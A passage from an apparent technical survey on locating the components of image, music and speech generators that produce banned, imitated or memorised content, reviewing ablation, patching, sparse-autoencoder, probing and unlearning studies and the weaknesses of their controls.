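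A dose-response check reduces the units' activations in stages, for instance by 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. If the units drive the prohibited content, that content should usually decrease as the reduction grows. If it drops suddenly only at the end, the intervention may have pushed the network into an unusual state. Other units may also have compensated until the reduction became too large, so an uneven curve does not disprove the link.

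The auditor should plot lawful content on the same curve. Chen and colleagues tested three settings of Safe Latent Diffusion, and their results illustrate why. This method steers the whole model instead of ablating units. The third column gives their body-part score, which is higher when a method focuses on sexual body parts.

| Setting | Unsafe images removed (%) | Body-part score (percentage points) | Distance, everyday captions |
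|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 58.43 | 12.03 | 24.02 |
| Strong | 80.22 | 5.98 | 27.72 |
| Maximum | 91.81 | 3.81 | 33.43 |

The stronger settings removed more unsafe images, but they were less specific and did more damage to everyday pictures. The first column alone would make the maximum setting look best.

Everyday captions are an easy test because few of them ask for anything close to explicit content. Lawful images that resemble explicit content, such as medical illustrations and art, are a harder test. In a hypothetical example, a platform bans explicit pictures of adults, and an auditor finds that ablating unit A reduces the share of explicit pictures generated from a set of explicit prompts from 60 to 6 per cent. The result holds for new prompts, ablating random units has almost no effect, and the dose-response curve is smooth. Unit B appears less important, because ablating it only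 reduces the share to 24 per cent.

The auditor then generates look-alikes and asks reviewers whether each picture shows what the prompt requested:

| Type of picture | Original model (%) | Unit A ablated (%) | Unit B ablated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pictures of adults | 60 | 6 | 24 |
| Anatomical drawings | 80 | 12 | 76 |
| Classical nude statues | 75 | 9 | 72 |
| Adult swimmers | 90 | 27 | 88 |
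| Clothed portraits | 95 | 92 | 94 |

Ablating unit A removes 90 per cent of the explicit pictures, but also 88 per cent of the statues and 85 per cent of the anatomical drawings. Unit A probably helps to draw bare skin or bodies in general. Ablating unit B removes 60 per cent of the explicit pictures and at most 5 per cent of any other type, so its link to the banned content is much more specific. A test that compared explicit pictures only with clothed portraits would not have revealed this difference, because ablating either unit has little effect on the portraits.

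The reviewers also matter here, because an auditor using a nudity classifier that counts statues as explicit would have recorded the statues' disappearance as further evidence tying unit A to explicit content.

### Offensive words inside images

Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to tie a specific part of a model to one kind of banned content, offensive text. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* studies the insults, slurs and sexually explicit words that image models write on signs and other objects. It builds on a finding by Staniszewski and colleagues that one to three attention layers determine which word appears.

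Detectors for visual content often missed offensive text in images. The table gives the percentage of these images that each detector flagged. The last detector extracts the text from the image and passes it to a classifier for toxic language.

| Model | MHSC | Stable Diffusion's safety filter | Text recognition and toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16 | 46 | 91 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14 | 33 | 76 |
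| DeepFloyd IF | 6 | 34 | 61 |
| SDXL | 7 | 27 | 50 |

Even reading the text often failed, because the models misspell words, though people can still recognise them. Context can also change what the text means. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) note in an earlier version of their paper that "yellow fever" on a hospital sign refers to a disease, but next to people of a certain ethnicity it may suggest a sexual preference.

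Existing methods for making models safer were not specific enough. AURA, a method that dampens neurons linked to toxic language, mainly made the model worse at spelling. It increased the number of single-letter changes needed to turn the requested word into the closest match in the picture by 2.56 for offensive words and by 2.20 for harmless ones.

Kumar and colleagues therefore retrained only the layers that Staniszewski and colleagues had identified. They created pairs of pictures that differed in one word, which was offensive in one picture and harmless in the other. During training, the model received the offensive prompt and a noisy version of the offensive picture, but had to produce the harmless picture. They used 337 word pairs for training and kept another 100 for testing. The table shows the average spelling distance before and after training.

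| Model | Harmless words, before | Harmless words, after | Offensive words, before | Offensive words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.27 | 4.34 | 1.84 | 5.47 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1.67 | 5.45 | 1.85 | 6.57 |
| SDXL | 2.35 | 7.10 | 2.11 | 7.80 |

The method worked best in Stable Diffusion 3, where the distance grew by 3.63 for offensive words and 2.07 for harmless ones. In SDXL, it grew by 5.69 and 4.75, so the method again mostly damaged spelling in general. In a user study, the share of offensive words that participants recognised fell from 78.67 to 26.56 per cent, but the share of harmless words they could read also fell, from 83.43 to 55.40 per cent.

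Two comparisons support the choice of the text-generating layers. When the researchers applied the same training to all the corresponding attention layers in Stable Diffusion 3, the distance for offensive words grew by only 0.49. The 2025 version had retrained the text encoder instead, which the later paper reports was consistently less effective. Retraining an equal number of randomly chosen layers would have been a better control, because it would have shown whether the benefit came from choosing the right layers or from training fewer of them.

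The original patching experiments had linked these layers to written words in general, and the model uses them as much to generate the text on a shop sign as to generate a slur. The distinction between offensive and harmless words came from the training pairs, which the researchers built from a list of words that a toxicity classifier had flagged.

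## What has been located inside audio models?

Music generators also have a few layers through which the prompt has most of its effect. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) found this in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* by applying activation patching to three open models: AudioLDM2, which has a U-Net; Stable Audio Open, a diffusion transformer; and ACE-Step, a transformer trained with flow matching.

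### The layers that control vocals, tempo and genre

The researchers took captions from MusicCaps, a public collection of music descriptions, and changed one attribute in each, such as female vocals to male ones or a slow tempo to a fast one. They used up to 256 pairs of captions for each concept. They then generated music from the changed caption while one cross-attention layer received the keys and values of the original caption. The impact of layer l on concept c is the usual patching score, with the effect of patching all the layers as the maximum:

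I(l, c) = [s(layer l patched) − s(no layer patched)] / [s(all layers patched) − s(no layer patched)]

Here s is the similarity between the generated music and the concept's name, measured by a separate model that compares sound with text.

The researchers averaged each layer's impact over all the concepts and kept the layers that scored at least 0.10.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Layers kept |
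|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 64 | 7 (numbers 45 to 51) |
| Stable Audio Open | 24 | 3 (numbers 12 to 14) |
| ACE-Step | 24 | 2 (numbers 7 and 8) |

Staniszewski and colleagues call these layers a "semantic bottleneck" that very different musical concepts share. They contrast this with image generators, where different kinds of content mostly depend on different layers. However, the study averaged each layer's score over 15 concepts, which favours shared layers. A layer that fully controlled one concept and had no effect on the rest would average 0.067 and miss the threshold. Someone looking for the source of one unusual kind of content would need the score for that content alone.

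A second experiment tested the bottleneck by steering. The researchers calculated the average difference in a layer's output between prompts with and without a concept, and added a multiple of that difference while the model was generating. Steering only the selected layers added more of the concept than steering every layer, for the same amount of change to the rest of the music. Steering every layer except the selected ones had almost no effect, and for female vocals it sometimes worked in the wrong direction. In a listening test with ACE-Step, listeners preferred steering only the selected layers in 47 per cent of comparisons and steering every layer in 15 per cent.

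The best place to intervene also depended on the method. AUSteer, an existing technique, selects entries of the activation vectors by how consistently they differ between paired prompts. It worked better when restricted to the layers found by patching, which suggests that selecting by consistency alone had picked entries in less important layers. Concept Sliders, which train small changes to the weights, became 21 to 25 per cent less effective under the same restriction.

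The concepts in the study were all lawful, and none was a named artist, a particular singer's voice or an existing song. If a prompt for a forbidden imitation acts through the same two layers as a prompt for jazz, finding those layers does not help distinguish forbidden output from permitted output. The researchers also tested only cross-attention, so they could have missed layers that fill in details the prompt leaves open.

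### Features that researchers could and could not name

In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which don't need a list of concepts in advance, on activations from two sizes of MusicGen. They ran about 160,000 music clips, most about ten seconds long, through each model and recorded activations at five depths.

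Naming a feature is harder in music than in text because one step of MusicGen covers only 20 milliseconds of sound. The researchers therefore averaged each feature's activation over a whole clip and used the ten clips with the highest averages to represent it. They calculated that a person would need more than 18 hours to listen to the clips for 655 features, so they used a multimodal language model and several music classifiers to suggest labels, and another model to score how well each label matched the clips.

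Some features matched genres, instruments and timbres. Others responded to clips that clearly shared a quality for which music theory has no established term. The larger model yielded thousands of usable features with some settings, while the smaller one rarely yielded more than 100. In a steering test, the researchers added individual features to the model while it generated music from the prompt "Simple melody", and looked for the features that brought the music closest to their own example clips. The test shows that some features affect the music, but it doesn't measure how many do.

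Singh and colleagues discarded features that were active in fewer than 1 per cent of the clips, because there were too few examples to interpret them. This step would cause problems in an audit. An artist with 100 clips in a collection of 160,000 accounts for only 0.06 per cent of it, so a feature specific to that artist, or to a single song, would be discarded even if the sparse autoencoder had learned it perfectly.

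Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on latents, the compressed representations of sound that generators work with, from three codecs. They then trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the autoencoders' features. Pitch had 66 possible values, and loudness and timbre had 20 each.

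| Property | Accuracy (%) | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 75–87 | 1.5 |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 56–63 | 5 |
| Loudness, the other two codecs | 17–49 | 5 |
| Timbre | 17–46 | 5 |

Timbre, a large part of what makes a voice recognisable, was among the hardest properties to predict. The researchers also measured it only as the sound's average frequency, with each frequency weighted by its strength, so two singers with equally bright voices would get the same value. They left rhythm, harmony and instrument identity to future work.

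They also traced pitch, timbre, and loudness as DiffRhythm, a song generator, turned noise into music in 32 steps. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre. Loudness had not fully settled by the end. These results describe the latent the generator produces but do not identify which parts of the generator produced it.

Speech models contain features that relate more directly to voices. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports features for phonemes, gender, accent, laughter, stuttering and breaths. The researchers tested automatic labels for one layer's features on held-out examples. They measured how often a label ranked an example that activated the feature above one that did not, where chance is 0.5. The labels scored 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for sound features and 0.558 for features that combined the two.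 An auditor interested in voices would therefore have to rely on some of the least reliable labels.

*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features averaged over an utterance to classify accents. A follow-up with the same main title works on single frames of speech and aims to steer age and gender as well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) applies the approach to emotion. Many people share an accent, age group or gender, so a feature for one of these does not identify an individual speaker.

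### Can a probe recognise the artist behind the lyrics?

*Ghost in the Encoder* tested whether ACE-Step 1.5 carries information about particular artists, whose imitation a platform might forbid. The researchers collected the lyrics of 20 songs by each of 100 popular artists and disguised any mention of the artists' own names. In the main experiment, they gave the model these lyrics without a caption or a reference recording. They averaged the activations at each point in the model over the whole song and trained linear probes to identify the artist. To test the finished audio, they trained the same kind of probe on vectors that a separate model, MuQ-MuLan, produced from it.

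| What the probe received | Artist identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Word counts from the lyrics | 8.5 |
| Token vectors that enter the lyric encoder | 15.3 |
| Output of the lyric encoder | 34.4 |
| Keys and values in the denoiser's cross-attention layers | 29.2 |
| Audio latent in the denoiser's last layers | 10–14 |
| Generated audio | 10.9 |
| Original recordings | 44.9 |
| Random guessing | 1.0 |

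Accuracy in identifying the artist more than doubled between the lyric encoder's input and output, so the encoder makes differences between artists much easier to detect than in the words alone. The noisy latent initially contains none of this information, which cross-attention then brings into the first layers of the denoiser. In the generated songs, the artist could still be identified at about 11 times the chance rate, but much less accurately than in the original recordings.

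Genre could explain part of the result, because the 100 artists came from five genres and a probe identified the genre correctly 76.4 per cent of the time. But a probe that knew the genre perfectly and nothing else would have to guess among 20 artists, and would be right only 5 per cent of the time. As a further control, the researchers repeated the test within each genre. Accuracy at the lyric encoder ranged from 33.8 per cent for country to 58.5 per cent for hip-hop. Hip-hop artists also have the most distinctive vocabularies, since word counts alone identified 40.3 per cent of them. Accuracy remained above 5 per cent in the generated audio:

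| Genre | Generated audio (%) | Original recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20.8 | 65.9 |
| Hip-hop | 18.0 | 44.5 |
| R&B | 16.5 | 51.0 |
| Country | 14.5 | 55.8 |
| Pop | 12.8 | 41.3 |

These controls rule out genre as the whole explanation, but they do not show that the model has stored the artists. The model's training data are undocumented, and the study has no comparison group of artists who were certainly absent from them. An encoder that had learned to represent rhyme, subject matter and sentence length could separate artists who were not in its training data. The probe on the generated audio has a similar weakness. MuQ-MuLan does not receive the written lyrics, but they are sung in the audio, and dense or repetitive lyrics affect how a song sounds whoever sings it.

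The researchers state that only a causal test could establish what the denoiser does with the information. Its early layers might turn the information into sound, change it into a form that a linear probe cannot read, or discard it. One possible test would remove the probe's direction from the lyric encoder's output while leaving the words unchanged. If the artist then became harder to identify in the music but the singer still sang the same lyrics clearly, this would be evidence that the model uses the direction to imitate artists.

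### Memorised music

*Ghost in the Encoder* contains some evidence that a model's imitation of an artist's style and its copying of songs can vary separately. When a language model inside ACE-Step 1.5 added its own caption to the lyrics, the probe identified the artist in the resulting music slightly less often, at 10.1 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent without the caption. Yet a system that recognises cover versions placed the original among its ten closest matches for 5.5 per cent of the captioned songs, compared with 2.2 per cent without the caption and 0.5 per cent by chance. The researchers suggest that the caption may help the model recognise a song from its training data. A probe for artists could therefore miss the condition in which copying is more likely.

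Memorisation can have legal consequences. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a July 2026 judgment, not yet final, in which the Munich Regional Court found that two versions of Suno, a commercial song generator, infringed six compositions. The court considered memorisation in the models as well as the copies made for training and the generated songs. Few developers of music models measure memorisation, despite these possible consequences. MusicGen's developers gave the model the beginning of a training item and counted how many tokens of the continuation matched the original, which tests the model's outputs rather than its internal components.

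Work on reducing memorisation has not located it either. *Mitigating Data Replication in Text-to-Audio Generative Diffusion Models through Anti-Memorization Guidance* (Messina, Ronchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares the unfinished output of Stable Audio Open with its training data at each denoising step. When the output comes too close to a training clip, the method steers the noise estimate away from that clip and its caption, and reduces the influence of the prompt. The researchers tested it with 60 clips from the densest parts of the training data, where they expected the most memorisation.

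| Measure | Without guidance | With full guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to training audio (CLAP) | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Similarity to training audio (MERT) | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.32 | 0.14 |

CLAP and MERT are models that represent audio as vectors. The method steers by CLAP similarity, so a large fall in that measure is expected. Similarity measured with MERT, which was not used for steering, fell much less. Modrzejewski and colleagues also cite a study in which comparing spectrograms detected memorised audio more reliably than comparing vectors of this kind. The match with the prompt fell by more than half in the measurements of Messina and colleagues, although they say in their abstract that the reduction does not compromise it. The method does not change the weights, and the experiment does not indicate which of them hold the copied recordings.

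### Where a speaker's identity passes through the model

A voice-cloning model copies a voice from a recording it is given. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether the speaker was also in the training data. They trained VoiceBox, a text-to-speech model, once with all the speakers in a large collection and once without ten of them. Given recordings of these ten people, the first model produced voices with a similarity of 0.708 to the real ones, and the second 0.687. The model's ability to copy them therefore hardly depended on having been trained on their voices. There may be no weights specific to such a voice for an auditor to find, although the activations still have to carry the speaker's identity from the recording to the new speech.

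Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, looked for information about speaker identity in the activations of F5-TTS, a diffusion transformer for speech. Their method, TruS, prevents the model from copying the voices of people who have asked not to be copied, and needs only one recording of each person. For every block and generation step, TruS averages the feed-forward outputs for recordings of 30 other speakers, then compares this average with the activation from the protected person's recording.

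TruS uses cosine similarity for this comparison, on the assumption that a low value marks a place where the speaker's identity is strong. It averages the similarity over the steps for each block, and selects the blocks whose average lies below

τ = μ + k · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the block averages. Within each selected block, it changes only the steps at which the similarity is below that block's own average. Both choices depend on the speaker. A larger k selects more blocks under this rule, although a remark in the paper states the opposite.

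At the selected places, the method finds the direction that leads from the reference to the speaker and subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

X_new = X − α · (X · S) · S

In an invented example with two numbers, suppose the reference P is (3, 1) and the speaker's activation X is (3, 5). They differ only in the second number, so the direction S is (0, 1) and X · S is 5. With α = 1.2, the value used in the study, the method subtracts 1.2 × 5 = 6 from the second number, giving (3, −1). The second number is now below both zero and its reference value of 1. As with the negative settings in SAeUron, a change this large can suppress a voice without showing how much the original activation contributed to it. S also contains everything else that distinguishes this recording from the average, such as an accent or background noise.

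Lee and colleagues tried several thresholds. The table shows how similar the generated voice is to the protected speaker's, and the percentage of words that a speech recogniser got wrong. Lower is better for both.

| Blocks changed | Similarity, speakers in the training data | Similarity, new speakers | Word errors, speakers in the training data | Word errors, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
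| None | 0.657 | 0.668 | 3.36 | 2.03 |
| Below μ − σ | 0.567 | 0.551 | 3.51 | 2.30 |
| Below μ | 0.538 | 0.494 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Below μ + σ | 0.477 | 0.488 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| All | 0.462 | 0.491 | 3.71 | 3.12 |

The researchers chose μ + σ as the best compromise. This threshold is not very selective: if the block averages followed a bell curve, it would select about 84 per cent of the blocks, while the lowest threshold would select about 16 per cent. Changing only the blocks selected by the lowest threshold achieved 46 per cent of the reduction achieved by changing every block for speakers in the training data, and 66 per cent for new speakers. This suggests that the blocks with the lowest similarity matter more than most, but that the others still carry a good deal of the speaker's identity. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen blocks would have tested the selection rule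 better.

In a separate test with emotional speech, the change reduced similarity to the speaker from 0.217 to 0.131 but left the emotion largely intact, with emotion similarity falling only from 0.732 to 0.723. However, the cloned voices were not very similar to the speakers even before the change.

### Steering compared with retraining

Kim and colleagues remove voices from VoiceBox by changing its weights. Their main method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), relies on VoiceBox speaking in a random voice when it receives only text. The original model generates speech this way, and a copy learns to produce that speech when it receives a recording of the protected person. For everyone else, the copy continues its ordinary training. A simpler method, Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU), uses existing recordings of other people as the training target.

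Lee and colleagues applied both methods to F5-TTS and compared them with TruS for ten people in the training data:

| Method | Training time (hours) | Similarity, protected speakers | Similarity, other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.657 | 0.678 |
| SGU | 48 | 0.106 | 0.290 |
| TGU | 430 | 0.510 | 0.549 |
| TruS | 0 | 0.477 | 0.678 |

SGU removed the protected voices most thoroughly but also made the model much worse at copying everyone else. TruS has the same score for other speakers as the original model because the researchers did not apply it to them. That score holds only if the system always knows whether a recording belongs to a protected person. A real service would have to recognise the voice first, and it could miss a protected speaker or block someone who sounds similar.

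TGU does far worse here than in the original study. With VoiceBox, Kim and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.169 for protected speakers and 0.631 for others, and human listeners also found that the protected voices no longer resembled the originals. The two studies used different speech models and similarity measures, and Lee and colleagues had to adapt TGU to F5-TTS themselves. Their comparison therefore does not establish that TruS suppresses voices better than retraining does.

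The papers also disagree about people whose voices were not in the training data. Lee and colleagues write that retraining methods cannot handle them, but Kim and colleagues used TGU to lower the similarity for one such speaker from 0.678 to 0.186. The clearer advantage of TruS is that it can protect another person without further training. But as with other steering methods, anyone with a copy of F5-TTS can run the model without it.

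### Rankings for prohibited audio

No known study ranks the units of an audio model by their contribution to prohibited content as such. Modrzejewski and colleagues write that little is known about the internal structure of music models. Kim and colleagues mention Audio Network Dissection, a framework that removes neurons associated with a particular concept, but they say its usefulness for tasks as complex as voice cloning is untested.

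TruS comes closest to locating a component that produces prohibited content. It selects the parts of a generator linked to one person's voice and shows that changing them makes the voice less recognisable. But it selects whole blocks, and it would select them the same way whether or not the person had agreed to the cloning. The artist probe concerns imitation more directly, but it doesn't test whether changing the model's internals affects the output. Patching experiments on music models do test this, though only with lawful concepts.

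Researchers could combine existing methods to study copied songs. They could take songs that they have permission to use and that a model is known to reproduce, then patch one layer at a time with activations from a run that produces a different song. A system that recognises cover versions could measure how far each patch reduces the match with the original recording, and researchers could rank the layers by that reduction. New songs in the same genre would serve as the control, since if patching a layer affected them just as much, the model would need that layer for music in general.

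## What happens when content is spread across many components?

Ablating a few components shows where content comes from only if a few components produce it. The method can fail when components can replace each other, or when each one contributes very little.

### Redundant and diffuse contributions

Suppose a model draws an object whenever at least one of two units is active. The units have activations a and b between 0 and 1, and

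output = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Consider two units with activations a and b that produce the output 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). With a = b = 1, the output is 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. Ablating the first unit sets a to 0 and gives 1 − 1 × 0 = 1, and ablating only the second also leaves the output at 1. Ablating both gives 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. An auditor who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole output.

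Gradients give the same wrong answer. The gradient of the output with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 when b is 1. Multiplying each value by its gradient, as CAD does with weights, therefore gives both units a score of zero. Once the auditor ablates the second unit, the first unit's gradient and score both become 1. Repeating a search after each ablation can therefore find units that the initial search missed. Insertion also works, because switching on either unit when both are off raises the output from 0 to 1.

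Suppose that 1,000 units contribute equally to the prohibited content. Removing the ten that rank highest removes 1 per cent of that content, and halving it requires removing 500. The ranking means little here, since removing any other ten units would have the same effect. Effects this small are also hard to distinguish from sampling error. If the content appears in half of all pictures and the rate falls in proportion, ablating one unit lowers the rate by 0.05 percentage points, while the standard error of a rate measured on 1,000 pictures is about 1.6 points.

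| Arrangement | Output lost, best single unit ablated (%) | Output lost, best ten ablated (%) | Output with one relevant unit on and the rest off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit produces the content | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two units is enough | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 units contribute equally | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The second column assumes that the auditor has found the best set of ten. A ranking based on single ablations would miss the redundant pair, because both units would score the same as the irrelevant ones.

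### Layers and weights can give different answers

Researchers disagree about whether image models spread concepts over many components. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to look for the layers that carry objects, styles, colours and actions in Stable Diffusion. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that other researchers had developed for language models.

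The researchers first generated a picture normally. Then they added random noise to the vectors for the key words in the prompt, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer matched the prompt. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring one of the U-Net's 70 layers to its activations from the normal run at every denoising step. If the picture matched the prompt again, they counted the layer as causal.

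Several layers passed this test, and which ones passed depended on the kind of content. The first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, a colour or an action. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered only for actions. The researchers concluded that knowledge in the U-Net is spread over many layers. In the text encoder, however, they found that only the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject, restored the picture.

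A restored activation also contains the results of earlier layers from the normal run. A layer can therefore pass the test because the information travels through it, even if its own weights hold nothing specific to the style.

Nguyen and colleagues examined individual weights and proposed the opposite hypothesis, that knowledge is stored in a small number of parameters. Their main evidence was that removing at most 0.1 per cent of the scored weights suppressed most of the targeted content.

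The two results are compatible because CAD chooses its weights row by row, so the content can be localised to a small share of the weights and still be distributed across many layers. In each linear layer that it edits, CAD removes at most a fixed percentage of the weights in every row of the matrix. In a network with 100 layers, each with 1,000 rows of 1,000 weights, removing one weight from every row would take out 100,000 of the 100 million weights, or 0.1 per cent, but would change all 100 layers.

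The row limit also prevented CAD from concentrating its selection in one layer, even if all the relevant weights were there. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how content is distributed between layers. A better test would select the highest-scoring weights from the whole network, without a limit per row, and count the layers they come from.

Concepts may also differ in how much of them lies outside the selected weights. Attacks with access to the edited model brought back a tench in 18 to 22 per cent of attempts, a church in 40 to 48 per cent, a parachute in 46 to 56 per cent and nudity in 68 to 69 per cent. Nudity may be more distributed than the objects, or some concepts may be easier to bring back or detect.

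### Where the prompt takes effect

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 study, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues first repeated the causal tracing on other models. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the causal layers were again spread densely over the U-Net. In SDXL, only about 5 per cent of the layers were causal, and in DeepFloyd they found no layer with a strong effect. Neither SDXL nor DeepFloyd had the single important place in the text encoder. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a tracing result for one model holds for another.

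They then tried a different intervention, giving a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the content, such as "a painting", while the other layers received the original prompt naming an artist. Starting with one layer, they enlarged the group until they found a position where the change removed the style. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, they looked for the position where a new prompt best updated the picture.

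Two to five neighbouring layers were enough in most models. The table gives the number of the first layer in each group.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL (70 cross-attention layers) | 45 | 15 | 45 |

OpenJourney has a similar architecture to Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its developers fine-tuned it on images from Midjourney. The locations were the same in both models. The researchers take this as a sign that location depends more on a model's architecture than on its training data. If so, an auditor could start with the location found in a base model when auditing its fine-tuned copies.

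DeepFloyd was an exception because the location depended on the prompt. The group for the British monarch started at layer 6 and the one for the president of the United States at layer 12, although both are facts about who holds an office. In a model like this, testing a few prompts from a prohibited category would not locate the layers responsible for the rest of the category.

The search considered only groups of neighbouring layers. For groups of five, this reduces the number of candidates among SDXL's cross-attention layers from about 12 million to 66. However, content that depends on two distant layers could look more widely distributed than it is, because only a large group would include both.

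The 2023 and 2024 studies reached different conclusions about Stable Diffusion 1.5 partly because they measured different effects. In the 2023 tracing experiment, researchers tested whether restoring one layer could bring the content back while the rest of the model worked from noisy text. In the 2024 experiment, most layers received a normal prompt, and researchers looked for the few whose prompt they had to change. Two cross-attention layers could introduce a style into the image even if many other layers were needed to draw it.

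### How many directions does a concept take up?

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and even a single head can handle more than one concept. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) therefore divided the heads into smaller parts.

Each cross-attention head multiplies the text vectors by a fixed matrix W to produce what it adds to the picture. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into a sum:

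W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a separate component. It measures how far a text vector points in the direction u, multiplies the result by the strength σ, and adds that amount to the image vectors in the direction v. To find the components for a concept, the researchers compared a prompt such as "a mountain in Van Gogh style" with "a mountain":

score = | σ · (c_concept · u − c_base · u) |

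Here c_concept and c_base are the average text vectors for the two prompts. Suppose one component has a strength of 2, and the two vectors measure 0.5 and 0.1 along its direction. Its score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Another component has a strength of 5, but the vectors measure 0.30 and 0.28 along its direction, so its score is only 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. A strong component can therefore rank low if its measurements for the two prompts are nearly equal.

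Bae and colleagues ranked the components from all the heads together and removed the highest-scoring ones. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, they had to remove the top 15 to 20 per cent to eliminate nudity. Removing more than 30 per cent could damage pictures in general. They also generated pictures with only the selected components active. The components for artistic styles produced patterns without a scene, those for neon light produced glowing outlines, and those for nudity produced complete human figures and their surroundings.

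The researchers conclude that nudity is represented more holistically than a style, but still occupies a compact part of the model. That part is compact only relative to the whole model. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 195 cross-attention heads, so if each has 64 components, 15 to 20 per cent of the total is roughly 1,900 to 2,500 components. The complete figures also suggest that the selection includes components for drawing people in general.

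Different concepts mostly used different components, although the concepts for related painters, such as Van Gogh and Monet, shared more of them. The important components did not always have the largest values of σ in their heads, so a search limited to the largest values would have missed some.

In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers removed the 20 per cent of components ranked highest for nudity. The share of I2P prompts that produced detected nudity fell from 25.0 to 4.2 per cent. On the most difficult set of adversarial prompts, it fell from 97.9 to 41.1 per cent. The removed components clearly contribute to nudity, but the model could often produce it without them on the most difficult prompts. The remaining nudity may come from lower-ranked components or from other parts of the network, since the analysis covers only what cross-attention heads add to the image.

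### Memorised images and the case for a few neurons

A memorised image is a much narrower target than a style or nudity, because the model reproduces one particular training image almost exactly. Memorised images are therefore useful for testing localisation, since researchers can check whether the model still produces a specific image.

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that cause Stable Diffusion 1.4 to copy training images. They used 500 prompts known to trigger copying. Some prompts make the model reproduce the whole image, which the researchers call verbatim memorisation. Others make it reproduce a template, such as the layout of a product photograph, while some details vary.

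An ordinary prompt produces different pictures from different starting noise, but a memorised prompt leads the model towards the same picture every time. This is already visible in the model's first noise estimate, so NeMo compares the first denoising steps from different starting noise and treats high similarity as a sign of memorisation. This is much faster than generating complete pictures.

The search has two stages. The first looks for neurons with unusual activations, using the standard score

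z = (activation − average for ordinary prompts) / standard deviation for ordinary prompts

NeMo first switches off neurons whose score is above 5 or below -5. If the model still shows signs of copying, NeMo lowers the threshold and adds the most active neurons from each layer until the signs disappear. It then switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and drops them from the list if copying does not return.

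For verbatim images, the final list had a median of four neurons, and for 28 prompts it contained just one. Two neurons accounted for 17 per cent of the verbatim prompts. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. For templates, the median was 21 neurons, and about a third involved 50 or more.

For verbatim prompts, switching off the selected neurons reduced the average similarity between generated pictures and the training images from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80, so the selected neurons had a specific effect on copying. Switching off up to 750 neurons had little effect on the quality of other pictures.

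However, the final list may leave out neurons that take part in copying. Suppose copying requires neurons A and B, and NeMo has switched off both. It first switches A back on. The image does not return because B is still off, so NeMo drops A from the list. When it then switches B back on, copying returns, so NeMo keeps B. The list now contains only B, although copying needs both neurons. The number of neurons on the list is therefore the number that is enough to interrupt copying when switched off, which can be far fewer than the number involved.

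Hintersdorf and colleagues say that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out. They searched only the value layers of cross-attention in the first half and the middle of the U-Net, where their earlier tests had shown the strongest effect. A neuron in these layers could pass on the signal to draw a certain book cover without storing any of the cover's details.

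In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) examined the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They selected weights by comparing Wanda scores for memorised prompts with those for an empty prompt. They did this separately for ten sets of ten prompts, each time selecting about 1 per cent of the weights in those layers.

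The ten selections overlapped heavily. Removing any one of them also reduced copying for memorised prompts that the researchers had not used to make that selection. This is good evidence that different memorised images depend on some of the same weights. The overlap alone would be weaker evidence, because comparing with an empty prompt could also select weights that respond to any text.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on a collection that repeated 100 images 50 times each. A standard extraction test recovered eight of these images before pruning and none afterwards. Pruning can therefore also keep this test from recovering newly memorised images, although the evidence comes from only eight images.

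### The images that pruning left behind

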